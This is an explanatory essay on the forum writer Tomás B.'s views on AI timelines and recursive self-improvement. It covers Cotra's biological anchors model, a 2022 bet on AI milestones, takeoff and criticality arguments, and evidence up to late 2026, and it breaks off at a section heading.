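# Tomás B. on AI timelines: the LessWrong posts, the replies and the record since 2022

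## Who Tomás B. is, and the dispute over AI timelines in 2022

Tomás B. posts on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning, artificial intelligence and threats to humanity's survival, and publishes science fiction under the pen name Tomás Bjartur. A short story ties the two names together: *The Company Man* (2025) appeared on LessWrong with Tomás B. in the byline, and Linch (2026), in the profile *Tomás Bjartur*, lists it among Bjartur's works. Linch reports that Tomás B. worked in web development before leaving it to write. That is not a background in AI research, and Tomás B. did not claim one. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a neighbouring site where the account name is Tomas B., a November 2022 comment arguing that AI was close to improving itself ends with the words "But then, I'm no ML expert." (ML is machine learning, the family of methods in which a program learns from examples.)

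LessWrong started in 2009, and its users were arguing about the dangers of AI long before chatbots made the subject popular. By 2022 some of them had chosen careers or made donations because of those dangers, so their views on when dangerous AI might arrive affected practical decisions. For example, someone who expected it within five years would have little reason to support a research programme that needed fifteen years to produce results.

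### The terms of the dispute

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability, and the estimate depends heavily on which level is meant. Many people on LessWrong talk about AGI, artificial general intelligence, which loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but two people who use the word may mean quite different machines. "Transformative AI" is meant to be a firmer term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, so an AI could pass every exam and still not qualify.

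Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take days or months, and a slow one years or longer. Timelines are a separate question, because AI could reach human level late and still advance quickly from there.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI is better than the last at building its successor. Once AI does all of the research, the reasoning goes, its abilities could grow exponentially, and superintelligence would follow soon after. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) lays out this reasoning but argues that automating research is not enough to produce superintelligence.

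Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Researchers had found that the error falls along a smooth curve as those three grow, so they could estimate how well a model would predict text before anyone had built it. But the curves don't show how low the error must be before a model can run a laboratory, so a forecaster who wants a date has to estimate that threshold some other way.

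### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, looked to biology for that finishing line. Cotra presented the method on LessWrong in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), asked for criticism and warned that the numbers were still in flux. The report became the common starting point for the argument over timelines. One commenter compared it to a climate model, and earlier forecasts to merely extending a temperature chart or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials.

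The first step is to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation; GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. Cotra's main anchors start from the human brain. Suppose a model has to do about as much computation per second as a brain does. Scaling laws then suggest how many training examples a model of that size needs. The remaining quantity is what Cotra called the effective horizon length: how much experience a model must go through before it gets a useful signal about whether it did well. For a language model guessing the next word this is about one second of human-equivalent time. For a skill that shows results only after an afternoon's work it could be hours. So the training requirement is roughly

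*F* = *f* × *h* × *n*

where *f* is the computation per second of experience, *h* the horizon length in seconds and *n* the number of training examples.

Nobody knew these values, so Cotra used ranges and several alternative anchors. One of the stranger anchors was based not on the brain but on all the computation that animal nervous systems had performed during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a single distribution of possible requirements.

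To estimate the supply of computation, Cotra projected how much a dollar would buy, starting from 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and doubling about every two and a half years, and how many dollars a developer would spend on one training run. Multiplying the two gives the largest run a developer could afford each year. *F* also falls over time as researchers find algorithms that get the same result from less computation.

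The date is then the first year when the affordable training run is at least as large as *F*. Since *F* is a spread of values, the answer is a spread of years. These are the years when somebody could pay for the run, and building the model would take longer.

In 2020 Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050, meaning it was equally likely to arrive before or after that year. In August 2022 Cotra shifted the estimates earlier, to about a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Cotra called the new numbers volatile too.

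In 2020 Cotra had pictured a transformative model as one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 Cotra thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough. This was the most important reason for the change, and it bears directly on what Tomás B. would argue that November. If human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, AI assistants that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them, and coding gives quick feedback, which keeps the horizon short. One lesser reason was that Cotra had underestimated, by almost a factor of ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

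One commenter objected that this assumes human labour is what limits AI research. The commenter argued that much of the recent progress on benchmarks had come from running fairly simple techniques on enormous amounts of hardware, and that a laboratory with unlimited tireless programmers would still have to wait for chips. The objection is serious, and it applies to any forecast that relies on AI speeding up its own development. Cotra's example assumes its factor of ten.

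Even the revised median was early by the standards of the time. A table by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, lists a median of 2052 for Cotra's original model and 2059 for a 2022 survey by the project AI Impacts. Several other models in the table have medians beyond 2100.

Cotra's method held up better than the date it produced. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation, and so more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress toward something as broad as transformative AI would be slower and settled on about 30%,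 but acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least attention. The measured figure for leading models turned out to be about 200%.

Because growth compounds, that matters a great deal. Cotra's assumptions about hardware, spending and algorithms together implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in the later data. Growth by twelve powers of ten, roughly the gap discussed in the essay, would take about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. This is only a rough check. Cotra did not expect spending to keep climbing at its early pace, which is one reason the model's median fell later than 2042. Marius Hobbhahn had already argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra allowed.

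### The bet of April 2022

Some people on LessWrong thought in 2022 that even Cotra's dates were much too late. A post that April put the chance above 30% that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, to sound the alarm. Its author later retracted it. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI forecasting researchers, thought the claim was badly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022).

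They named seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by the deadline.

| Milestone | What counted |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | An average above 80% in every subject |
| Size of a training run | More than 10³⁰ FLOP, or $1 billion at cloud prices, for a single model |
| MATH, a set of competition problems | Above 90% without a calculator |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Above 80% on the competition-level problems, first attempt only, passing every test |
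| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal |
| Household robot | Loads a dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes reliably, at close to human speed |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

The bet had two versions, one running to January 1, 2026 at even odds and the other to January 1, 2030 at three to one. According to an update in the comments, Tomás B. took the 2026 version, $500 against $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500. Nobody else took the even-odds bet. Tomás B. wrote in the thread that this probably ought to count for something, "but still I foolishly think I will win."

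The other side began to give up in less than a year. In the summer of 2022, Google's Minerva model solved more than half of the MATH problems. Barnett, who had relied on other people's descriptions of the test, downloaded it and found that a large share of the questions were routine. Barnett's estimate of the chance of winning the 2026 bet dropped to about 50%, and by November Barnett expected to lose. Barnett conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu on December 23, so Tomás B. won by concession two years before the bet was due to end.

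When Barnett conceded, it wasn't clear that any milestone had been met. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects, and Barnett doubted that it had done that. Barnett conceded anyway, judging that the bet was very likely lost and that winning on a technicality would not be interesting. A LessWrong reader who later reviewed the list noted that all the mathematics and benchmark milestones had been met, which was more than the two the takers needed to win. The robot and Tesla milestones had not yet been met.

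The wager and the remark about expecting to win are decent evidence that, in 2022, Tomás B. thought two or more of the seven milestones were more likely than not to be met by the start of 2026. At even odds, a $500 stake has an expected gain of 500*p* − 500(1 − *p*) dollars, where *p* is the chance of winning, and that is positive only if *p* is above one half. Tomás B. was right about the milestones, and two people who study the subject had bet money on the opposite.

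Winning the bet is not evidence of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Barnett said in the thread that the milestones fell well short of AGI, and had chosen benchmarks because people who disagree about takeoff can agree on a test score. Nor does winning show special insight into AI, since someone with no opinion about superintelligence could have taken the bet because its terms were weak. Barnett later reviewed the terms and found problems with most of them. Random guessing already scores 25% on MMLU, flawed programs could pass the APPS tests, and the cost of training runs was on trend to reach a billion dollars. Barnett wrote that anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen that the predictions were poor.

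The near-absence of other takers is weak evidence in the other direction. Several commenters pointed out that money is worth less to somebody who expects a catastrophe before the payout. Others saw no conflict between the bet and the post that prompted it, since a person can give dangerous AI a 30% chance and still decline a bet that is worth taking only above 50%.

Barnett's own forecasts differed widely between the two questions. In December 2022, when Barnett already expected to lose, *Updating my AI timelines* gave a median of about 2047 for transformative AI. The following year Barnett explained that if AGI only meant very high scores on college exams, the median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. For AI that radically transforms the human condition, it had moved from about 2070 to 2047. Barnett largely attributed the remaining gap to delays that regulation, war and other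 setbacks might cause.

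## The November 2022 argument that AI was close to improving itself

Tomás B. made the argument in a comment on Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), which put new inputs into Cotra's biological anchors model and moved its median from about 2052 to about 2036. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on November 16, 2022, and Tomás B. replied 87 minutes later. The comment there appears under the name Bjartur Tómas, which reverses the order of the pen name. Tomás B. also posted the comment on LessWrong, where several people answered it.

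### Hobbhahn's changes to biological anchors

Hobbhahn, an AI researcher, kept Cotra's method and changed what went into it.

| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to become twice as efficient | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Time for a dollar to buy twice the computation | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| A model's computation per second, against a brain's | About 10 times | About a third |
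| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% |
| Weight on the genome anchor | 10% | 1% |
| Year with a 10% chance of an affordable run | About 2032 | About 2025 |
| Year with a 50% chance | About 2052 | About 2036 |
| Year with a 75% chance | About 2085 | About 2052 |

The estimate of a model's computation fell about thirtyfold, which is equivalent to five doublings of affordable computation. Hobbhahn's reason was that a person, unlike a machine, sees little data and can't study in a thousand places at once, so the brain has to be larger than it would with plentiful data. Hobbhahn admitted that the brain also has to save energy, which might mean it is already very efficient.

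Hobbhahn gave the evolution anchor less weight because gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network by small corrections, is much more efficient than evolutionary methods. Hobbhahn also distrusted the genome anchor, which derives a model's size from the amount of information in the genome. The only change that pushed the date back was an assumption of slower hardware progress, which Hobbhahn later decided was probably a mistake.

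The objection closest to Tomás B.'s interests was that Cotra's 2020 report left out AI that helps to improve AI. Such AI might speed up matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's running time, or assist with research directly. Hobbhahn called this automation loop "a crucial component for AI timelines".

Hobbhahn added up to four years to the 2036 figure for building the model and for its effects to reach the economy. Hobbhahn's personal median, which also allowed for wars, pandemics and unknowns, was about 2041. In a later review attached to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn moved it to 2030 or earlier. An update to the post specifies that this date is for AGI, and that Hobbhahn was by then mostly confused about transformative AI. The 2036 figure fits current opinion better than the one it replaced, since *What Happened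 With Bio Anchors?* puts the current range of opinion on AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### The comment

Tomás B. began by calling many people's dismissal of recursive self-improvement "a cached thought that needs to be refreshed." On LessWrong, a cached thought is a conclusion that someone reached, or picked up from others, and now repeats without rechecking. Tomás B. granted that the dismissal may have been sane two years earlier, when models with any chance of understanding code or mathematics seemed a long way off. By November 2022, after Minerva's results on the MATH problems, they no longer seemed so remote.

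By November 2022, models could read programs, so people could no longer ignore self-improvement on the grounds that no model could. Several of the replies included other reasons for ignoring it.

Tomás B. then asked what the world would look like on the edge of a "criticality threshold", and answered with a list of signs. Models would be making large strides in coding and mathematics, developers would be feeding the whole scientific literature into language models, and corporations would be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on coding models while trying all the obvious improvements. Tomás B. implied that this was already happening.

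These signs are weaker evidence than they look. Someone who put the threshold in 2045 would also have expected the models of 2022 to be getting better at code, since models have to do that before they reach the threshold. The signs are therefore strong evidence against the view that language models would never manage code, but only slight evidence against Cotra's revised median of 2040. The spending mostly shows what companies hoped for.

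Some of the evidence was hearsay about GPT-4, which OpenAI released four months later. Tomás B. called one article about the model garbage, but passed on "slightly-more reliable rumors" that GPT-4 was amazing and that its developers were making easy gains by improving the training data. Readers couldn't check these rumours, but the argument doesn't depend on them much, because it also rests on public progress in code and mathematics.

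Tomás B. thought the threshold required "a model capable of understanding the code that produced it", along with some scientific intuition and common sense. A model that can explain a training program line by line understands it in one sense, but to set off a chain of improvements it would also have to find changes that make the next model better, and test them. Presumably this is where it would need scientific intuition. Tomás B. didn't say how much would be enough, so two people could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold.

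Tomás B. gave no year or probability, saying only that the threshold "no longer seems very far away". That could mean two years or fifteen, so nobody can score the comment the way they could score the bet.

### Models too weak to start the reaction

One reply used the nuclear comparison to argue against the conclusion. A bomb needs weapons-grade material, and with anything less it heats up and blows itself apart before much has happened. The language models of 2022 could "babble" out code that sometimes worked, but developers had not trained them by rewarding correct code. The reply's author predicted that the first generation of self-written improvements wouldn't run, so the process would stop immediately.

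That was a fair description of 2022, and it is compatible with Tomás B.'s claim, which was that models were near the threshold, not that any had crossed it. The commenter also granted that models would be strong enough one day, and pointed out that decades of physics and plutonium purification came before an event that lasted milliseconds.

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter added three requirements to the list: a broad set of training tasks, a scoring rule for choosing between candidate AIs, and software modular enough for a machine to redesign. A more charitable explanation of why people ignored self-improvement also appeared in the thread. It held that sceptics were following the evidence they had, because past systems had been too simple to gain anything from self-improvement, while making transformers (the network design behind modern language models) bigger plainly worked.

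### What the nuclear analogy implies

When an atom splits in a chain reaction, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one further split on average, and grows if each causes more than one. A reactor running steadily is critical, meaning that the average is exactly one, so criticality does not by itself mean an explosion.

For AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Here is an illustration with invented figures. The first round of self-improvement adds 10 units of ability, and each later round adds *q* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds the total gain is

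10 × (1 − *q*ⁿ) / (1 − *q*)

or simply 10*n* when *q* is exactly 1.

| Factor *q* | Gain after 10 rounds | Gain after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.2 | 260 | 1,867 | None |

The gains never total more than 50 with a factor of 0.8, but they pass 50 in the fourth round with a factor of 1.2.

Near the threshold, the two cases are hard to tell apart at first. Factors of 0.95 and 1.05 give totals of about 80 and 126 after ten rounds, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide, but about 185 and 2,093 after fifty. Early gains from AI-assisted research therefore wouldn't show whether the process could sustain itself.

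The example also wrongly assumes that ability has a natural unit. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the problem with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means exponentially in strength. If each round of improvement adds 100 Elo points, the ratio of each gain to the last is exactly 1 when measured in Elo, which is the threshold, but about 1.8 when measured in strength, which is well above it.

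### Whether scaling laws put the factor below one

In late 2022 one LessWrong writer tried to estimate the factor from scaling laws. These are power laws, in which each further improvement takes more computation and data than the last. For example, if the error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, doubling the computation cuts the error by about 3.4%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. Unless a better model also brings its developer far more chips, each round yields less than the one before, and the factor is below one.

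The writer concluded from this only that making existing models bigger was unlikely to cause a rapid takeoff by itself. A larger model might still cross some threshold that made other ways of improving possible. There was little evidence about AI inventing better algorithms, and no machine-designed training method was in wide use. Researchers had started training models on their own best outputs, and the writer guessed, with 65% confidence, that repeating this would bring diminishing returns.

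Tomás B. answered arguments of this kind in another comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tomás B. wrote that scaling laws "are not laws of nature" and that there were worrying signs that three techniques might break them: selecting training data more carefully, curriculum learning (presenting material in a helpful order, usually easy before hard) and synthetic data (examples that a program generates). Tomás B. thought language models would probably help with all three, and would have stayed worried even if the models proved useless for designing new network architectures. This claim is more specific than the one about understanding code, because it describes a way for one model to improve the next without a new architecture.

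Existing research supported the point about data. *Beyond neural scaling laws*, a 2022 paper, showed that in theory error could fall exponentially as the dataset grows, much faster than a power law, if developers discarded the least useful examples. The whole gain depends on having a good way to rank the examples.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, supports much of what Tomás B. wrote. It argues that clear scaling laws exist only for the relationship between a model's size, the amount of data from one fixed distribution, and the error on that same kind of data. Getting better at predicting random internet text eventually does very little for original mathematics, because the relevant material is so rare. A much smaller model can learn the skills developers want if they train it on text closer to those skills, which the essay gives as a main reason why tiny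 models now outperform huge ones from a few years ago. Better data moves the developer onto a different scaling curve, which isn't exactly breaking a scaling law, but it means a forecast based on the old curve is too pessimistic.

Synthetic data has also caught on. According to the essay, developers use it to produce examples of rare skills, and they also pay people to do difficult tasks and record their reasoning. This paid work matters for Tomás B.'s argument because a process that still depends on it is not yet sustaining itself. Curriculum learning has fared worst, and the essay calls the idea that models need easy material before hard material "completely false", because an untrained transformer seems able to learn almost any kind of text. Its author warns that much of this is practical intuition, so the essay is better evidence of what developers do than of why it works.

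### Matching the speed of a whole field

Another commenter replied that progress in machine learning is hard, and that a single AI would change timelines only if it could improve itself almost as fast as all the humans working on it could. The commenter saw no reason to expect such superhuman research ability before other kinds of superintelligence.

If an AI adds a tenth to the field's rate of progress, ten years of work takes about nine. To cut it to five, the AI has to contribute as much as everyone else combined. The reply is right that a modest contribution changes little at first, but it is about one AI competing with the field, whereas a developer can run many copies and have them work with its staff. According to Fortune (2026), by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday, although that ratio doesn't measure how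 much faster the research went.

Whether the contribution then grows depends on two effects that economists include in their models of research. Ord sets out a version in which *A* is the efficiency of AI researchers, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many of them. The rate of progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*ʳ, with *r* = 1 + λ − β

where *c* is a constant. The value of λ is at most 1, and it is lower the more that researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The value of β is higher the faster good ideas become hard to find. If λ is larger than β, then *r* is above 1 and growth outruns any exponential. If *r* lies between 0 and 1, efficiency keeps rising at an increasing pace but more slowly than an exponential. The chain-reaction picture, with its fixed factor, has no room for that middle case, in which self-improvement neither dies out nor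 explodes.

This gives people who disagree something to measure. But the equation treats chips only as hardware for running AI researchers, so it doesn't account for the objection already raised against Cotra that experiments need chips too.

### Months or years

One person in the thread accepted that automation speeds up research and that research brings more automation, but expected this to take years and doubted stories of enormous gains within days. Another commenter expected it to take months and worried that OpenAI might adopt self-improvement as an explicit engineering goal. Tomás B. didn't say in the original comment how long the process would last.

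People can agree about the threshold and still disagree about how long each round takes. In the illustration above, ten rounds with a factor of 1.2 add about 260 units. That takes ten months if each round lasts a month, and ten years if each lasts a year. A commenter gave computer chips as an example of a slow loop. Engineers have used existing chips to design better ones for decades, but chip design depends only loosely on having better chips, and Intel could probably manage with computers five or ten years old.

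Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term also used for nuclear chain reactions. In a bomb it is a tiny fraction of a second, but for AI it depends on what is being improved. Changing the software around a model can be quick, while training a new model or developing a new chip process takes much longer. Ord expects many of these rounds to take months or years.

Ord's main result concerns growth that would reach infinity by a fixed date. Many models of self-improvement produce this, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. Such growth is impossible if rounds of self-improvement have a minimum length, however much each round adds, because only finitely many fit before any date. The rounds have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the last. Infinitely many would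 then fit into five years. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop shrinking after the twelfth, about 4.7 years in, and each later one takes a month.

Takeoff can still be fast when rounds are long. Ord gives the example of a process in which each round adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. At six months a round, these five rounds take two and a half years.

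## Later posts, and how the 2022 argument has fared

After winning the bet in 2023, Tomás B. kept writing about AI on LessWrong, mostly in quick takes, which are short posts on a user's own running thread. Three of them relate to how AI progress might unfold, but none gives a year or a probability.

The fiction comes closer to the 2022 argument. In *The Company Man*, which Tomás B. posted in September 2025, a technology company runs an effort called The Project to build an AI that trains better AIs. The narrator builds training environments for agents whose job is to build more training environments. The agents' abilities level off below those of the best human researchers, but the narrator is confident that The Project will succeed. In *That Mad Olympiad* (2025), as Linch describes it, AI writes so much better than people that talented children compete at imitating it, and the narrator calls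 one of them "better than any human writer was before 2028". The date is a plot detail, not a forecast. In April 2026, Linch judged that AI fiction was still well below the best human work but catching up quickly.

### Economic growth and slow takeoff

One quick take from 2025 touched on a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a slow takeoff. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. A slow takeoff would therefore still be very fast, but people would see a few years of very strange economic statistics before the most extreme changes.

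Tomás B. wrote that people forget "we have seen little evidence so far", at least in economic growth, that we live in the world Christiano predicted. The remark came in a post about the engineer Eric Drexler's vision of nanotechnology, in which machines build things molecule by molecule. Tomás B. is convinced that such machines are physically possible and suspected that some arguments for a slow takeoff depend on denying it. Tomás B. didn't explain the connection, but presumably a superhuman AI with these machines could skip the years of building ordinary factories, when output would visibly climb.

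A commenter replied that nanoscale research had advanced steadily, but nobody had built Drexler's universal assembler. The commenter mainly blamed a lack of support from the wider culture, and suspected that researchers' fears of causing extinction had also slowed the work. Space colonies, the commenter added, had not been built either, although engineers had worked out many of the details in the 1970s. These examples are a good reason not to infer "soon" from "physically possible", although an AI that did the design work would remove at least one of the obstacles.

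Another commenter thought that even Christiano's slow takeoff was far steeper than anything the nanotechnology sceptics expected. If so, Tomás B. was arguing with two groups that have little in common. The same commenter saw a possible benefit in not developing nanotechnology. If superintelligence needs much more computing hardware, this would slow it, just as not improving chip factories would. Tomás B. had also listed extra computing power among nanotechnology's indirect risks.

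The lack of growth counts against Christiano less than it may seem to, because people who expect a fast takeoff also expect ordinary growth beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had made this point in an earlier exchange about Christiano's views. He objected to a description of fast takeoff in which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000%. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% until AI killed everyone more or less at once, so there would never be a year of 3,000% growth to measure. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, as long as an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the latter.

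Tomás B.'s observation is therefore a fair correction to anyone who thinks a slow takeoff is already visible in the statistics, and it still held in late 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Companies were spending enormous sums, but mostly on imports. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". These figures cover only the US, while Christiano's definition concerns the whole world, but they are so far below 19% a year that this hardly matters.

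Each year of ordinary growth makes a slow takeoff harder to combine with short timelines. Suppose that world output first doubles within a single year in 2030. For Christiano to be right, it would also have to double between the start of 2026 and the start of 2030, since growth in earlier years was too low to help. If it grew by 3% in 2026, it would then need to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 should therefore probably doubt that the four-year doubling will come first. This difficulty doesn't arise for someone who expects the transformation in 2045.

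### Benchmarks for self-improvement

In April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data with the aim of automating the whole economy. Barnett and Besiroglu had bet against Tomás B. three years earlier. In a post with a satirical image, Tomás B. doubted that Open Philanthropy, which had funded Epoch, should have funded "these guys".

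One objection was that Open Philanthropy had paid for Epoch's work and, as far as anyone in the thread knew, had given Mechanize nothing. This raised the question of whether a funder should turn down a useful organisation because some of its staff hold beliefs that might later lead them to do harmful work. Another complaint was that readers couldn't tell how much of the remark was a joke, which made it hard to answer and likely to set people against each other. One commenter didn't necessarily dispute these points but found the sequence of events disturbing and didn't think doing nothing was the right response. Tomás B. later removed the remark.

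Tomás B. admitted that the text was mostly there to introduce the picture, but gave a reason for the hostility: "creating benchmarks to measure things adjacent to RSI is likely net negative". RSI is recursive self-improvement. Tomás B. compared such benchmarks to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous to study it, and worried that measures often become targets. Once developers can score how well a model does AI research, they can train models to raise the score.

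The mechanism is plausible, and Mechanize's plans include both benchmarks and training data. But a laboratory that wants to automate its research has good reason to write its own tests, so public ones mostly help outsiders, who would otherwise have to rely on what the laboratories choose to reveal. One of the best pieces of public evidence on Tomás B.'s 2022 argument comes from such a test, which Epoch AI ran in 2026. How much harm public benchmarks do depends on how much they help developers beyond the tests those developers would have built anyway, and nobody in the thread tried to estimate that.

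### Hand-written AI after AGI

Another quick take relayed a question from Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025), a podcast interview with a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Sutton also wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay arguing that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

Patel wondered whether this was true only because computing power grew exponentially while the supply of skilled people hardly grew. Since labour would also become plentiful after AGI, Patel asked whether researchers might then go back to "good old-fashioned AI", in which people write the rules of thought by hand. Tomás B. found the question very interesting, pictured "three billion philosophers writing lisp predicates" (Lisp was the programming language of much early AI research), and added that the same consideration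 applies to theoretical alignment work, which also needs much skilled thought.

The scenario starts after AGI, so it contains no information about when AGI will arrive. It matters for takeoff, because a shortage of chips for experiments would slow self-improvement less if AI labour could replace some of the computation.

A former robotics developer replied that the argument was important but unconvincing. A robot's input is an enormous array of numbers, the developer wrote, and nobody knows how to write a Lisp function that counts the palm trees in a photograph. In the developer's experience, even the simplest workable methods for handling objects in a cluttered room had come to involve a great deal of linear algebra and calculus. By contrast, the developer found it almost magical to see robots with learned controllers put away groceries in a demonstration by the robotics company Figure.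 But the question concerns huge numbers of superintelligent programmers, and the developer admitted to not knowing whether the objection would hold for them, so the reply leaves the question open.

Sutton's own view challenges the 2022 argument more. As Dwarkesh summarises it, language models can't learn on the job, and no amount of scaling will fix that, so AI will need a new architecture. If Sutton is right, language models may never become researchers who build up experience as people do. Self-improvement might get around this, because a developer can use one model's discoveries to train the next, but each round would then take at least as long as a training run.

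### Coding and mathematics

AI progress in coding and mathematics, which Tomás B. counted among the signs of a nearby threshold, has gone much further since 2022. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes many well-known reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Benchmarks used to consist of short text questions that were easy to grade and that human experts answered better than models did. Test designers now have to relax at least one of those conditions.

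AI progress in mathematics is now measured by open problems. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three preprints the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large table of numbers, though short sequences can compute a closely related quantity, the determinant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step.

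Coding has also advanced a long way, although there is still room to improve on the harder tests. The company Cognition (October 2026), in *FrontierCode 2.0*, introduced a test that grades a change to a program by whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. About half of the changes still fail, but they are judged by the standard of a working professional, and in 2022 people were still arguing about whether generated code would run at all.

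The claims about progress and money both held. Hundreds of millions of dollars for coding models now looks small compared with what Furman expects to be one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

They did worse as signs of an imminent threshold. Models have improved greatly over four years, so the same sign was present in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and it can't have meant each time that the threshold was months away. Tomás B. had already asked about such signs in an earlier LessWrong post, *What would it look like if it looked like AGI was very near?*, which invited readers to imagine that AGI had arrived ten years on and to describe the symptoms that should have made it obvious. The ten years were part of the exercise, not a prediction. One reader took the title as an allusion to Wittgenstein, who was told that it looks as if the sun goes round the earth and asked what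 it would have looked like if it had looked as if the earth was turning. It would have looked the same. The world may likewise look much the same to people living in it ten years before AGI as it does two years before.

### Scaling laws

Some strong new evidence supports the 2022 claim that scaling laws "are not laws of nature". In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. From these figures, the evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss, the measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

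A rough calculation shows why extra chips alone are an unlikely explanation. Suppose that loss follows a simple power law,

*L* = *k* × *C*⁻ᵃ

where *C* is the computation used in training and *k* and *a* are constants. If *C* grows fourfold a year, the logarithm of the loss falls by the same amount each year. To make it fall seven times as fast on the same curve, *C* would have to grow by a factor of 4⁷, or about 16,000, every year. Nobody can buy chips at that rate. The developer must have moved to a better curve, through better data, better algorithms or both.

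The faster fall in loss is the sort of thing Tomás B. expected, but it came later than the wording suggested. Tomás B. wrote in 2022 of signs that were "already" worrying, and the acceleration began more than three years afterwards. It is also unclear from the loss alone which techniques caused the acceleration. Any of the three that Tomás B. named might have contributed a lot or very little. OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so training on more similar code could lower the figure without an equal improvement elsewhere.

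Tomás B. had also expected language models to help find the improvements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already had in mathematics. This suggests OpenAI didn't think the avalanche had started in pretraining. AI may well have contributed to the gains of 2026, but the loss curve doesn't show how much came from AI and how much from human researchers.

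### Scientific intuition and common sense

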